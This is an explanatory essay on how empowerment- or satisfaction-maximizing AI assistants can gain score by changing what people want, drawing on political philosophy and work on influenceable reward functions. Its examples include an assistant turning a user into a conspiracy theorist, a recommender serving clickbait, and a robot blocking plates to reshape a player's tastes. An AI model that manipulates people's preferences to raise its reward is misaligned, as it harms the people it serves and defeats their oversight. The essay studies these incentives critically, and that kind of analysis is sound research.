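# Incentives for empowerment-maximizing assistants to change what people want

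## How a person's control is measured, and how changing the person can raise the score

An empowerment-maximizing assistant is an AI system that chooses actions to increase a person's control over the world, instead of working out what the person wants and providing it. The person an assistant serves is its principal. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure control, and an empowerment-maximizing assistant tries to increase its principal's score on such a measure.

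Control depends on both the person and the world, so an assistant can change either one. If a door is locked, the assistant can unlock it. Under some formulas, it can get the same credit by making the person stop wanting to go through. Which formulas have this flaw, and how badly, depends mostly on whether and where they include the person's goals.

### Why anyone would leave goals out

In the more familiar approach to assistance, the assistant infers people's goals from what they do. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, describe how this can fail if the assistant's model of human behaviour is wrong, for instance because people are less rational than it assumes, or if the true goal is missing from its list of candidates.

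In a small simulation, a person stands on a grid among blocks that only the assistant can move, and heads greedily for a goal that the assistant can't see. With the person at the centre and four blocks around them, an assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct, succeeded in all 100 trials. Its success rate fell to 50% when it had to consider every space on the grid, and to 55% when it had two candidates that were both wrong. In the failures, the assistant pushed a block onto the goal, and the person stopped next to it and gave no further evidence about where they were going, so neither moved again before time ran out. An assistant that maximized the person's control succeeded in every trial, but successful trials took longer on average (4.8 steps, against 2.57 for the assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct).

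The simulated person's goal never changes in this toy example, so it can't show whether an assistant would try to change that goal. But it does show why maximizing empowerment is attractive, since clearing obstacles in general is a decent policy when you don't know where somebody is going.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) avoid relying on people's actual goals, partly because those goals change and are non-identifiable, which means that the same behaviour fits several different goals and more observation won't settle which is right. Options don't have this problem to the same degree, since most of them are useful for many purposes. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) found some support for that in gridworlds in *Conservative Agency*. Their agent did a task while preserving its own ability to achieve randomly generated goals. As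 few as five random goals were enough to deter side effects such as shoving a crate irreversibly into a corner, even though nobody had told the agent that the crate mattered. The experiment preserved the agent's own abilities, so applying the result to a person's abilities takes a further step, but the reasoning is the same, because protecting the means to arbitrary goals will often protect the means to the right one.

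### Control as channel capacity

The first measure comes from Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*. They wanted a general-purpose drive for natural and artificial organisms, and they observed that more sugar gives a bacterium more options, just as more status does for a chimpanzee and more money does for a person. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the work that followed, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

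The 2005 definition treats actions as messages and the later state of the world as what comes out at the far end of the line. It uses mutual information, written I(A; S), which is the number of bits that the outcome S carries about the action A. To get it, take the uncertainty about S before anyone knows the action, H(S), and subtract the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, H(S | A). Empowerment is the largest value this can reach over all possible ways of choosing actions, which information theory calls the capacity of the channel:

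E = max over p(a) of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A can be a single action or a sequence of n actions, with S measured n steps later. In the original paper, S is whatever the agent's own sensors pick up, but in work on assistants it is usually the state of the world.

When every action has one certain result, knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the result, so the formula's second term is zero and empowerment depends only on the number of distinct outcomes. If a person can reliably bring about any of k distinguishable outcomes, she has log₂ k bits of empowerment, which is one bit for two outcomes, three bits for eight, and zero bits if everything she does ends the same way. Different ways of reaching the same outcome count only once. Du and colleagues describe a robot that can open four doors, one of them too small for the person and two of them leading to the same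 place. Opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening two that she can fit through and that lead to different places.

Because of the "max", empowerment does not depend on how the person actually behaves. Someone who has taken the same door every morning for twenty years has as much empowerment as someone who picks one of the same doors at random. Empowerment does not depend on the person's goals either, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how this can lead an assistant to choose an interface that is useless to her. In the paper's example, a person has four possible goals and three time steps, and an assistant chooses between two interfaces. One is a board of seven switches that do nothing for any of the four goals. At each step the person can flip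 one switch or leave them all alone, which is eight choices, so three steps give 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The other interface lets her achieve whichever of the four goals she holds, with certainty, but gives only about 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximizes channel capacity chooses the switches.

Even a measure that doesn't refer to goals can reward changing the person. Klyubin and colleagues list two ways for an agent to gain empowerment. It can move to a part of the world where its actions have more effect, or it can modify its own sensors and actuators. For a human principal, the second way includes getting glasses, a prosthetic arm or driving lessons. These change what she can do and notice, but don't determine how she uses those abilities.

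### Control as the ability to reach many goals

A second family of measures takes goals into account. A goal can be written as a reward function R, which gives each state of the world a score. The attainable utility of that goal is the most reward anyone could collect under R from the present state, with later rewards discounted. It is usually written V*(s), the optimal value at state s. Attainable utility depends on both the state and the goal. For example, a person at an airport has high attainable utility for seeing Lisbon and low attainable utility for spending the afternoon in her own garden.

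Power is then the average of this over many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Subtracting R(s) removes credit for merely being in the present state, over which nobody has any control, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the future gets more weight. Suppose each state gets a random desirability between 0 and 1. In a dead end, where the only possible future is to stay put, power is 1/2, the average of one draw. Where the agent can settle for good in either of two states, it is 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

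The average needs a set of goals and a weight for each. When fixed in advance, this weighted set is called a reference distribution, and it strongly affects the scores. If all the weight is on the single goal of being in the dead end, the dead end has the greatest power of any state. These measures therefore still depend on judgments about which goals matter, which a designer makes before the assistant has met the principal.

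### A kitchen with three dishes

An example shows how differently these scores respond to a change in the person. A diner can order soup, fish or cake. Soup arrives with probability 1.0, fish with 0.6 and cake with 0.3, and a failed order brings an empty tray. The diner loves cake. An assistant can improve the kitchen or change what the diner wants.

One possible score is her chance of getting her favourite dish, which starts at 0.3. Another is the equally weighted average of her chances of getting each of the three dishes, (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.633. A third is the channel capacity from her order to what arrives on the tray, which is about 1.26 bits, compared with log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits for a perfectly reliable kitchen.

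| What happens | Chance of getting her actual favourite | Average over the three dishes | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet: she loves cake | 0.300 | 0.633 | 1.26 bits |
| She comes to love soup, kitchen unchanged | 1.000 | 0.633 | 1.26 bits |
| Fish improves to 0.8, she still loves cake | 0.300 | 0.700 | 1.37 bits |

If the score is based on the person's actual favourite, the assistant gains 0.7 by turning a cake lover into a soup lover, without changing anything in the kitchen. To gain the same 0.7 by changing the kitchen, it would have to make cake arrive every time. Improving the fish would earn nothing, because she doesn't want fish. The assistant therefore has an incentive to change her preference if persuading her is easier than fixing the oven.

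By contrast, her change of taste adds nothing to the other two scores, while raising fish from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 0.067 to the average and about a tenth of a bit to channel capacity. Ignoring changes of taste is an advantage if the worry is an assistant that tampers with tastes. But it also makes these scores a bit odd as measures of help, since the assistant gets credit for a dish the diner never orders and no extra credit for starting with the cake.

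### Direct pressure, indirect pressure and indifference

Three labels will save a lot of repetition. They are coinages for this comparison and don't come from the papers.

An objective puts direct pressure on a person's goals when its score depends directly on her actual goals or behaviour, so that changing them changes the score even if nothing else in the world changes. The favourite-dish score is an example. You can easily detect direct pressure by varying the diner's goals or behaviour while keeping the kitchen the same, and checking whether the score changes.

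Indirect pressure takes longer to spot. Here the score doesn't depend on the diner's actual goals, but her goals shape what she does later, which leads to situations that score higher or lower. Suppose the assistant's score is the average over the three dishes, added up every day for a year, and the diner controls the kitchen's budget. She loves cake, so she spends nothing on fish. If the assistant gets her to love fish, she hires a better fishmonger, fish goes to 0.8, and the score is 0.067 higher on every remaining day. The assistant therefore gains by changing her tastes. The daily gain in this kitchen is about a tenth of what direct pressure offered, but nothing keeps it small in general, because it depends on how much the person's actions affect the world. Comparing scores at one moment will miss the effect. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare scores at a single fixed state, and note that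 a deployed objective would add up scores over the states that the assistant's policy visits.

An objective is indifferent when it neither rewards nor penalizes a change of goals as such. The average over dishes and channel capacity are both indifferent at any given moment, which leaves the diner's tastes unprotected. If the quickest route to better fish also puts her off cake for life, the score rises by 0.067, with no penalty for the lost taste. Indifference at each moment also doesn't rule out indirect pressure over a year, as the fishmonger example shows.

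To see which label applies, it helps to ask where the person's goals enter the formula. There are four possibilities that matter here.

They may enter nowhere, as in channel capacity. Direct pressure on goals is then impossible, at the price of the seven useless switches.

A measure of a person's control may use her actual goals, as with the favourite dish. Max Harms's measure of power, discussed later, also uses the principal's own values.

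The diner's wants may affect the score only through her actual behaviour. If the empowerment formula drops the "max" and uses the orders she really places, it measures how much her real choices determine what arrives. (A variant called effective empowerment is of this general type.) A devoted soup lover scores zero bits, since an observer who already knows she will order soup learns nothing from the tray. A diner who orders each dish a third of the time scores about 1.24 bits in the same kitchen. An assistant maximizing this score again has a direct incentive to change her tastes, but toward varied ones rather than easily satisfied ones.

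A person's goals may instead enter the formula as a fixed reference distribution. The formula then measures how well she would do at each goal on a list if she were pursuing it, whether or not she is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the goal "counterfactual" in measures of this kind, which include Heitzig and Potham's objective. Fixing the distribution removes the direct pressure to change what she wants. But suppose an engineer has the assistant update the weights from the diner's recent orders. A diner who now orders only soup will soon have all the weight on soup and a score of 1.0. The score then depends on her actual goals again, so the direct pressure returns.

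### Teaching somebody and changing what they want

A useful assistant will often change people without changing their goals. The formulas suggest one way to distinguish teaching a person from changing what she wants. Teaching alters how well she would do at a given goal, while changing what she wants alters which goal she has. Suppose the fish order fails so often because the diner fills in the form wrongly. Showing her how to fill it in raises her chance of getting fish if she ever wants it, and by the same amount whether she now prefers fish or cake. A measure that averages over a reference distribution of goals would rise after this lesson, but not if the assistant persuaded her to stop wanting cake.

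Outside the formulas, the line between informing someone and changing what she wants is harder to draw, because information changes wants too. A diner who learns what goes into the cake may stop wanting it, and most people would call that informing her. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decades of work in psychology and behavioural economics to argue that people have no finished set of preferences for an assistant to leave alone. After a choice, people often come to value the option they took more and the rejected one less. People also favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by survival rates than by death rates, though the probabilities are identical. On this view, even asking someone what she wants helps to form the answer. Kanwal and Tran also point out that societies deliberately shape some wants and approve of doing so, for example through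 moral education and public health campaigns against smoking. Because they think some influence is unavoidable, they would have designers govern an AI system's influence on preferences by limiting manipulation and requiring that people endorse the changes on reflection.

Method alone doesn't separate acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts definitions based on method: coercion restricts a person's acceptable alternatives, persuasion appeals openly to her capacity to deliberate, and manipulation covertly subverts her decision-making, often through weaknesses she isn't aware of. But the paper also describes two AI agents that give someone the same nudge to stand up, one because her vital signs suggest a health risk and the other mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rule. The paper counts the first as support and the second as possible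 exploitation, and it concludes that current frameworks can't reliably distinguish support, persuasion and manipulation in such systems.

The scores in the kitchen example are much cruder than any of these definitions. If the score depends on the diner's actual favourite, the assistant gets the same 0.7 whether she came to prefer soup after tasting a good one or after hearing the assistant disparage the cake for a month.

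## Freedom as getting what one wants, and Isaiah Berlin's objection

The diner who earned a perfect score by coming to love soup resembles an older example from political philosophy, the contented slave, who has learned to want only what his master allows. Nothing stops the slave from getting what he wants, so if freedom means getting what one wants, he is perfectly free. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, but it is harder to avoid than it seems.

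### Berlin's definition and his correction

In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", the philosopher Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty, the absence of obstacles that other people put in one's way, from positive liberty, being in control of one's own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) illustrates the difference with a driver who turns left and then right through an empty town. Nobody blocks any road, so she has negative liberty. But she lacks positive liberty, because she is addicted to cigarettes and makes those turns out of desperation to reach the tobacconist before it closes, even though she will probably miss a train she cares about.

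In the original version of the lecture, Berlin described negative liberty as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling a person's desires, which is close to how most people use the word "liberty". Under this definition, an obstacle counts only if it blocks something the person wants, so a person can become freer either by removing the obstacle or by no longer wanting what it blocks.

In the lecture, Berlin criticized the idea that people can become free by giving up their desires. Someone with a wounded leg, he said, can escape the pain by healing the wound or by cutting off the leg. He thought ascetics and Stoics who train themselves out of their desires were doing the latter, and he refused to call the result liberty. In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he conceded that his own definition had the same fault. If freedom depended on satisfying desires, he wrote, he could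 make people free by conditioning them to lose whichever desires he had decided not to satisfy. In the terms of the previous section, the definition puts direct pressure on what people want.

Some philosophers accept that people can become freer by desiring less, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Macmurray as an example. The view has some appeal in the case of a monk who has chosen his discipline, but much less in the case of a victim of brainwashing. Defining freedom as getting what one wants gives no way to tell the two cases apart, because neither person has any unfulfilled desires left.

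### Counting doors, wanted or not

Berlin proposed judging a person's freedom by the choices open to her instead of by her desires. He compared these choices to doors. Her freedom depends on how many doors are open and how wide, whether or not she wants to walk through any of them. A slave who no longer wants to leave is then as unfree as before, because the gate would still stop him if he tried. Carter and Kramer (2008), in *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom*, report that liberal theorists of negative freedom have generally held that whether someone wants to do a thing is irrelevant to whether he is free to do it.

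The remedy works only if an obstacle counts as interference before anyone runs into it. Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, imagines a theorist who thinks a prison wall interferes with a prisoner only while he is pushing against it. On that view, the prisoner could free himself by sitting still. Goldwater answers that the wall interferes throughout the prisoner's sentence because it removes choices he might otherwise make. Similarly, he argues that a law against doing something makes people unfree to do it, even if they never try and the police never come to their door.

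Philosophers also disagree about which shut doors count. Berlin was concerned with doors that other people close, so being unable to jump ten feet is not a loss of liberty. Philosophers often narrow this to constraints that somebody imposes intentionally. Hindriks (2016), in *Freedom under an Indifferent Dictator*, argues instead for counting every constraint that somebody is morally responsible for. None of these views refers to what the constrained person wants.

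Berlin took desires out of the definition of freedom, but they can still affect how much weight each possibility gets in measuring someone's overall freedom. In a footnote to the lecture, he said he thought overall freedom depended on how many possibilities a person has, how hard each one is to realize, how far other people deliberately open or close them, how much society values them, and how important they are in the person's plan of life. He admitted that counting the possibilities could never be more than impressionistic, but including the plan of life creates a larger problem. If a slave's plans have shrunk to fit his master's estate, the possibilities beyond it have little importance in those plans, so losing them hardly reduces his overall freedom by this measure.

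### Pettit's extension to powerful friends

Philip Pettit, the best-known contemporary defender of the republican view of freedom, argued in "The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference" (2011) that Berlin did not take his objection far enough. Suppose you face a choice between A and B, and someone powerful will block B, the option you prefer. Pettit attributes to Thomas Hobbes the view that you are free as long as the option you prefer is open. Berlin's objection is that you could then free yourself just by coming to prefer A. Since nobody can become free that way, freedom requires both options to be open.

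Suppose that instead of changing your preferences, you flatter the powerful person until he is happy to let you do either. Both doors are open, so you are free by Berlin's standard. Pettit finds this just as absurd. He argues that if you can't free yourself by adapting to a master, you can't do it by ingratiating yourself with one either. On his view, an option must stay open regardless of what you or anyone else wants, so nobody may have the power to close it at will. Pettit calls this freedom as non-domination.

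The parallel is not exact, because successful flattery makes B available, while talking yourself into preferring A leaves B unavailable. Somebody could therefore consistently reject liberation by adaptation and accept liberation by flattery. She would have to add that the flatterer's freedom is insecure, since it lasts only as long as the master's good mood. Much of the disagreement between Pettit and his critics is about whether an insecure option is less of a freedom or the same freedom held less securely.

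Carter and Kramer can count the insecurity as a loss of freedom without adopting Pettit's definition. As Goldwater summarizes their argument, the master leaves the slave alone only because the slave behaves subserviently, and would interfere if he stopped. The slave is therefore not free to do B while holding his head up, and lacking that combination of options makes him less free in the negative sense. Pettit objects that this makes the slave's unfreedom a matter of likelihood, whereas slavery ought to entail unfreedom. Harbour, in *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012), thinks Pettit's answer to Carter and Kramer leads to a dilemma. Pettit could escape it by conceding that domination takes no freedom from a person who regards it as consistent with her own best interests. That would be awkward for him, because it would again make her freedom depend on her attitudes.

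Goldwater challenges the example on which the argument rests, Pettit's "lucky slave", whose kindly master never interferes with him. Suppose the slave asks to leave, or to keep his children from being sold. A master who agrees to everything, including the slave's departure, no longer has a slave, and one who refuses anything interferes. The man can be both enslaved and free from interference only if he never wants such things, which makes him the contented slave again. Goldwater concludes that Pettit conflates the two cases, and that a slave with a truly non-interfering master is impossible.

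This seems right about legal slavery, where the law enforces the master's power whatever his temperament, but it less clearly answers Pettit's general point. An employer in a one-company town may have no legal title over anyone and still be able to ruin whoever displeases him. Goldwater could say that living at the employer's mercy is itself a lasting interference, since Goldwater thinks being subject to another's will constrains people even when nothing happens. But interference that requires no act looks a lot like what Pettit calls domination.

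### Sour grapes and deliberate self-change

The argument so far treats every loss of desire alike. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, thought the way a desire changes matters too. His *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they were sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. The fox's taste adjusts to what he can get, through a process he neither chooses nor notices, and this relieves the tension of wanting something he can't have.

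Elster calls changing one's own desires on purpose "character planning". He contrasts it with adaptive preference using the example of a man who fails to get a promotion. If the man finds himself thinking that the top job was never worth having, his preference is adaptive. If he decides to rearrange his life so that he can enjoy the leisure his present job allows, he is planning his character. Elster adds that sour grapes usually lowers the value people put on what is out of reach, while character planning usually raises the value they put on what they already have.

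He also distinguishes adaptation from learning. Someone who moves to a city, comes to prefer it, and would prefer the country again if she moved back has merely adapted to her surroundings. If she has learned something about the two ways of living, she should still prefer the city after moving back.

Elster's main target was utilitarianism, which judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. He asked why satisfying wants should be the standard if a lack of options has already shaped them. He suggested measuring freedom by counting the things a person is free to do and also autonomously wants to do, weighted by importance. He also gave a partial test of autonomy. If a person wants to do something, and knows that they are free to do it and free not to, then necessity can't have produced the want. The contented slave fails this test because he wants to stay on the estate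 but isn't free to leave it, so his contentment may be only resignation.

In John Christman's account of positive liberty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, whether people are free likewise depends on how they form their desires. For Christman, a woman who follows her community's strict religious doctrines is free if she rationally weighed them against other reasonable options that were available to her. She is unfree if her desire to conform came from indoctrination or deceit, even if she lives the same way.

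These accounts help distinguish between the monk and the victim of brainwashing, who looked identical under Berlin's first definition. But they require a lot of information, because two people who hold the same preference and behave identically, one having planned to acquire it and the other having drifted into it, can be told apart only by their histories. Forming a desire in the right way also doesn't give a person more options. A slave who deliberately trains himself in Stoic philosophy is still a slave, even though his desires may be fully his own.

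### Ranking menus by how much freedom they offer

If desires are so unreliable, the obvious response is to ignore them and count options. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu examined this approach in "On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice" (1990), which began the formal literature on measuring an individual's freedom, according to *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (2023). They proposed three axioms for ranking finite menus of options by the freedom of choice each offers.

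- **Indifference between no-choice situations.** All menus with only one option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- **Strict monotonicity.** A menu of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Each of these sounds harmless, but together they imply that, in any transitive ranking, one menu offers at least as much freedom as another if and only if it has at least as many options.

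To see why, suppose Marta can teach in the village school, run the family shop, or sort gravel by hand for no pay. By the first axiom, "teach" alone ties with "gravel" alone. If the shop is added to both, then by independence "teach or shop" ties with "gravel or shop". Swapping options one at a time in this way shows that all menus of the same size tie. By strict monotonicity, "teach or shop" ranks above "teach". If gravel is added to both, then by independence "teach, shop or gravel" ranks above "teach or gravel", so a menu of three ranks above a menu of two. Repeating this step shows that every larger menu ranks above every smaller one.

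So a menu of teaching and shopkeeping offers no more freedom than a menu of shopkeeping and gravel. Pattanaik and Xu were unhappy with this result, and they blamed independence. A menu with only a train and a menu with only a blue car may offer equal freedom. But if a red car is added to both, the first menu offers two quite different ways to travel, while the second offers little more than a choice of colour.

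Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, objected to an earlier step in the argument, denying that all menus with one option offer equal freedom. He thought that someone who must hop home on one leg is less free than someone who must walk home normally, as she would have chosen to do anyway. For Sen, any sensible judgment of how much freedom a menu offers must consider what people prefer and have reason to value. But he also counted options other than the best one. A person who fasts and a person who starves eat equally little, but the one who fasts could have eaten, and Sen thought that having this option matters even though she turned it down.

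Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had already suggested a middle course in "Evaluating Choice" (1982), which was to consider what a reasonable person might prefer rather than what the person choosing actually prefers. An option adds significantly to a menu if some reasonable person could choose it over every other option on the menu. Pattanaik and Xu (1998) later turned this idea into a formula that counts only the options that are best under at least one reasonable set of preferences.

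### One menu under the three rules

Suppose Marta most wants to be a doctor, but the only medical school doesn't admit women. On a scale from 0 to 10, she rates medicine 9, teaching 4, shopkeeping 2 and unpaid gravel sorting 0. The table shows how her situation scores under Berlin's original definition and then under three rules for ranking menus. The rule based on her own preferences adds up her ratings of the options open to her. It is cruder than anything Sen proposed, but it is about the simplest way to let her preferences matter. The last column is based on the assumption that a reasonable person might choose medicine, teaching or shopkeeping first, but never unpaid gravel sorting.

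| What happens | Is her favourite open? (Berlin, 1958) | Number of options (Pattanaik and Xu) | Sum of her own ratings (after Sen) | Options a reasonable person might choose (Jones and Sugden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | No | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| The medical school admits her | Yes | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| She goes off medicine (9 falls to 1) | Yes | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| She comes to love the shop (2 rises to 10) | Yes | 3 | 14 | 2 |
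| A second gravel heap becomes available | No | 4 | 6 | 2 |

A change of taste can alter only Berlin's original score and the sum of Marta's ratings, and the two respond to different changes. Sour grapes makes Marta free under Berlin's original definition but doesn't change the sum, because medicine is closed to her and so wasn't contributing anything. The sum rises if she learns to love something she already has, such as the shop, which would add 8 points, almost as much as the 9 she would gain from getting into medical school. Each of Elster's two typical results therefore corrupts a different measure of freedom.

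Sour grapes still distorts the sum, though less visibly. Once Marta has gone off medicine, admitting her to medical school adds 1 point instead of 9. A reformer who used the sum to decide which doors to open would see the least value in opening those that had been closed longest. In his work on welfare, Sen repeatedly warned that people who have been deprived for a long time adjust their hopes to what seems feasible, which is a good reason not to take Marta's ratings at face value.

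Counting options avoids these problems, but it treats a second gravel heap as adding as much to Marta's freedom as a place at medical school. The reasonable-person rule gives the most sensible answers in the table. Under this rule, opening the medical school increases her measured freedom, while extra gravel and changes in what she wants have no effect. But the rule would still count both a red car and a blue one, since one reasonable traveller might prefer the red and another the blue.

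It also needs somebody to say what a reasonable person might want. If the answer comes from what people in Marta's town want, and the women there have all given up on medicine, then medicine drops off the list and opening the school adds nothing to the score. The score can therefore still change when a whole population's tastes change, though not when one person's do. The discussion of Pettit shows how easily this happens. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit describes Nora, the banker's wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, as having all the latitude that a European woman of her time could have wished for. Goldwater replies that an American woman of this century would wish for far more, such as property of her own or a no-fault divorce. He thinks at least some of Nora's preferences must have adapted to what the law allowed.

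*Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* rejects the appeal to reasonable preferences and argues that no such remedy is needed. It claims that a person's own preferences, once she has taken everything into account, still carry information about whether having an option contributes to her self-expression. Sen's example of fasting suggests how this could work. Someone who would never eat during a fast can still care that food is available, because otherwise her refusal expresses nothing. Similarly, Marta might no longer want to be a doctor and still mind that the school won't admit her. That would protect the measure against much ordinary adaptation, but it is harder to see how it would help if she had also stopped minding being excluded.

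## Assistants scored by satisfaction when they can change what satisfies

Developers often train AI systems by finding out what people like and rewarding the system for producing more of it. If the system can also affect what people like, it can satisfy them by ridding them of desires that are hard to satisfy, as Berlin feared. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out when a system would get more reward by changing what people like. They also compared eight ways of scoring an assistant, and found that each one either can reward unwanted influence or rules out a great deal of help.

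### A model in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning trains a system by reward, usually on a task described as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each step. The system's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over H steps, where H is called the horizon. The reward function stays the same throughout.

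Carroll and colleagues use a family of reward functions instead, written R_θ, with one for each condition θ that the person might be in. They call θ a cognitive state, and it includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition probabilities become

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action a can change the world from s to s′, the person from θ to θ′, or both.

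In this model, any of the reward functions can score any step, even one that happens while the person is in a different condition. A sober man may have firm views about what his friends should do when he is drunk, then reject those views once he is drunk. The model includes both opinions and doesn't specify which should count.

In the main example, an assistant can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he goes back to his ordinary self. Bob the conspiracy theorist and ordinary Bob score these actions very differently.

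| Who is judging | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts out ordinary and scores each step using the preferences he has when it begins. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, for a total of 100H − 200 over H steps. Doing nothing earns 10H. Over two steps, doing nothing earns more, 20 to 0. Converting Bob earns more over three steps, 100 to 30, and over ten, 800 to 100. Ordinary Bob would have given the ten steps of conspiracy theories a total of −1,000.

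Even if these numbers are right, concluding that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist assumes that the two Bobs' satisfactions can be measured on one scale and added up, which philosophers dispute. Ordinary Bob's −100 may also be too small, because he should object more strongly when many steps of delusion lie ahead. Carroll and colleagues answer that if ordinary Bob can raise his figure to outweigh everything that comes later, the conspiracy theorist can raise his in return, and so on without end.

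The same scoring rule can go wrong even when both versions of a person agree. In another of the paper's examples, a person in her original condition gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, she gives them 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone by 5 points in both conditions, but the influenced version rates both options 20 points higher. Over ten steps, the assistant earns 50 points by leaving her alone and 185 by influencing her at every step but the last.

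This is close to the purest possible case of making somebody easier to please. The paper argues that the change goes against her preference both before and after it happens, and that this consistent preference deserves respect even if she now gets more out of everything. If the extra 20 points only mean that she now gives higher scores for the same experience, the change hasn't benefited her at all.

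### Eight ways of deciding whose preferences count

Two more of the paper's examples help distinguish the eight scoring rules. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then be miserable and rate his life at −10 per step. In the other, a recommender system can show a reader ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait pleases her more at first, but then she loses trust in the recommendations and gets less out of all of them.

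The table gives the action that scores best under each rule.

| Scoring rule | Whose preferences judge each step | Ordinary Bob | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's own at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, with clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Convert him | Push him into poetry until the last step | News |
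| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step without the assistant | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's own at that step, but the assistant may not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
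| Myopic reward | The person's own at that step, and the assistant looks only one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry | Clickbait until she loses trust |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

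Real-time reward and final reward both give the assistant a direct incentive to change what people want. Final reward is more dangerous for Bob because his original objections never count. Even with a one-step horizon, converting him earns 100, because the converted Bob judges the outcome, while doing nothing earns 10.

The pressure isn't always so large. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person playing *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. Each finished dish takes three onions and one plate and is worth 25 points to the person, plus one point for each delivery of the kind he enjoys. He therefore gets 26 points per dish if he only enjoys delivering plates, and 28 if he only enjoys delivering onions. The person comes to enjoy whatever he does, so under real-time reward the robot gains by blocking the plates until someone who prefers plates gives up and learns to enjoy delivering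 onions. The gain is 2 points on 26, or about 8%.

The obvious fix is to judge all outcomes by the preferences the person started with. This removes the direct incentive to change what people want, because doing so no longer raises the assistant's score by itself. But it doesn't help Derek. A poet's life scores highly by his original ambition, and the misery that follows is never counted. The reader has the same problem, because the clickbait is still scored by the preferences she had when she trusted it, even after she stops trusting it.

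Scoring the assistant by initial reward can also give it an incentive to keep people as they are. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when they meet, the assistant's best policy under this objective is to keep feeding him conspiracy theories, and to reconvert him if he recovers. In the cooking game, a plate lover who delivered an onion would start to enjoy delivering onions and spend less time on plates, so the robot scores higher by keeping him away from the onions. This is indirect pressure against a change of taste. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which studies the problem across populations, adds that systems tied closely to users' past preferences become steadily more misaligned as circumstances change.

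Natural shifts reward lets the judge develop, but only as the person would have developed without the assistant, so it doesn't hold someone to the judgments they had at twenty. However, it doesn't reward the assistant for helping people become better judges than they would have become anyway. It also still leads the assistant to push Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

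Privileged reward works well if the designer picks the right preferences. Ordinary Bob's preferences are a good standard to judge by, but Derek's ambition is a bad one. A designer who could reliably tell which preferences deserve to be privileged, however, would already have solved most of the problem.

### The cautious rules, and how much help they allow

The remaining protection, constrained real-time reward, restricts the assistant to policies under which the person's preferences develop exactly as they would if the assistant did nothing (the null policy). In all five of the paper's main worked examples, the best policy under this rule was inaction, which in the news example means showing ordinary news.

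ParetoUD tries to permit more policies. It allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as the null policy. Among the policies that pass, it rejects any policy if another is better for some version of the person and no worse for the others. It works best in cases like the paper's example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every possible version of Taylor considers staying undecided the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career.

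More often, one of the possible selves objects. Under ParetoUD, inaction was again the best policy in four of the five main examples. The exception was Charlie, who drinks less water than he means to. His assistant may get him to drink more by making him anxious about dehydration. The paper expresses uncertainty about whether to approve of this.

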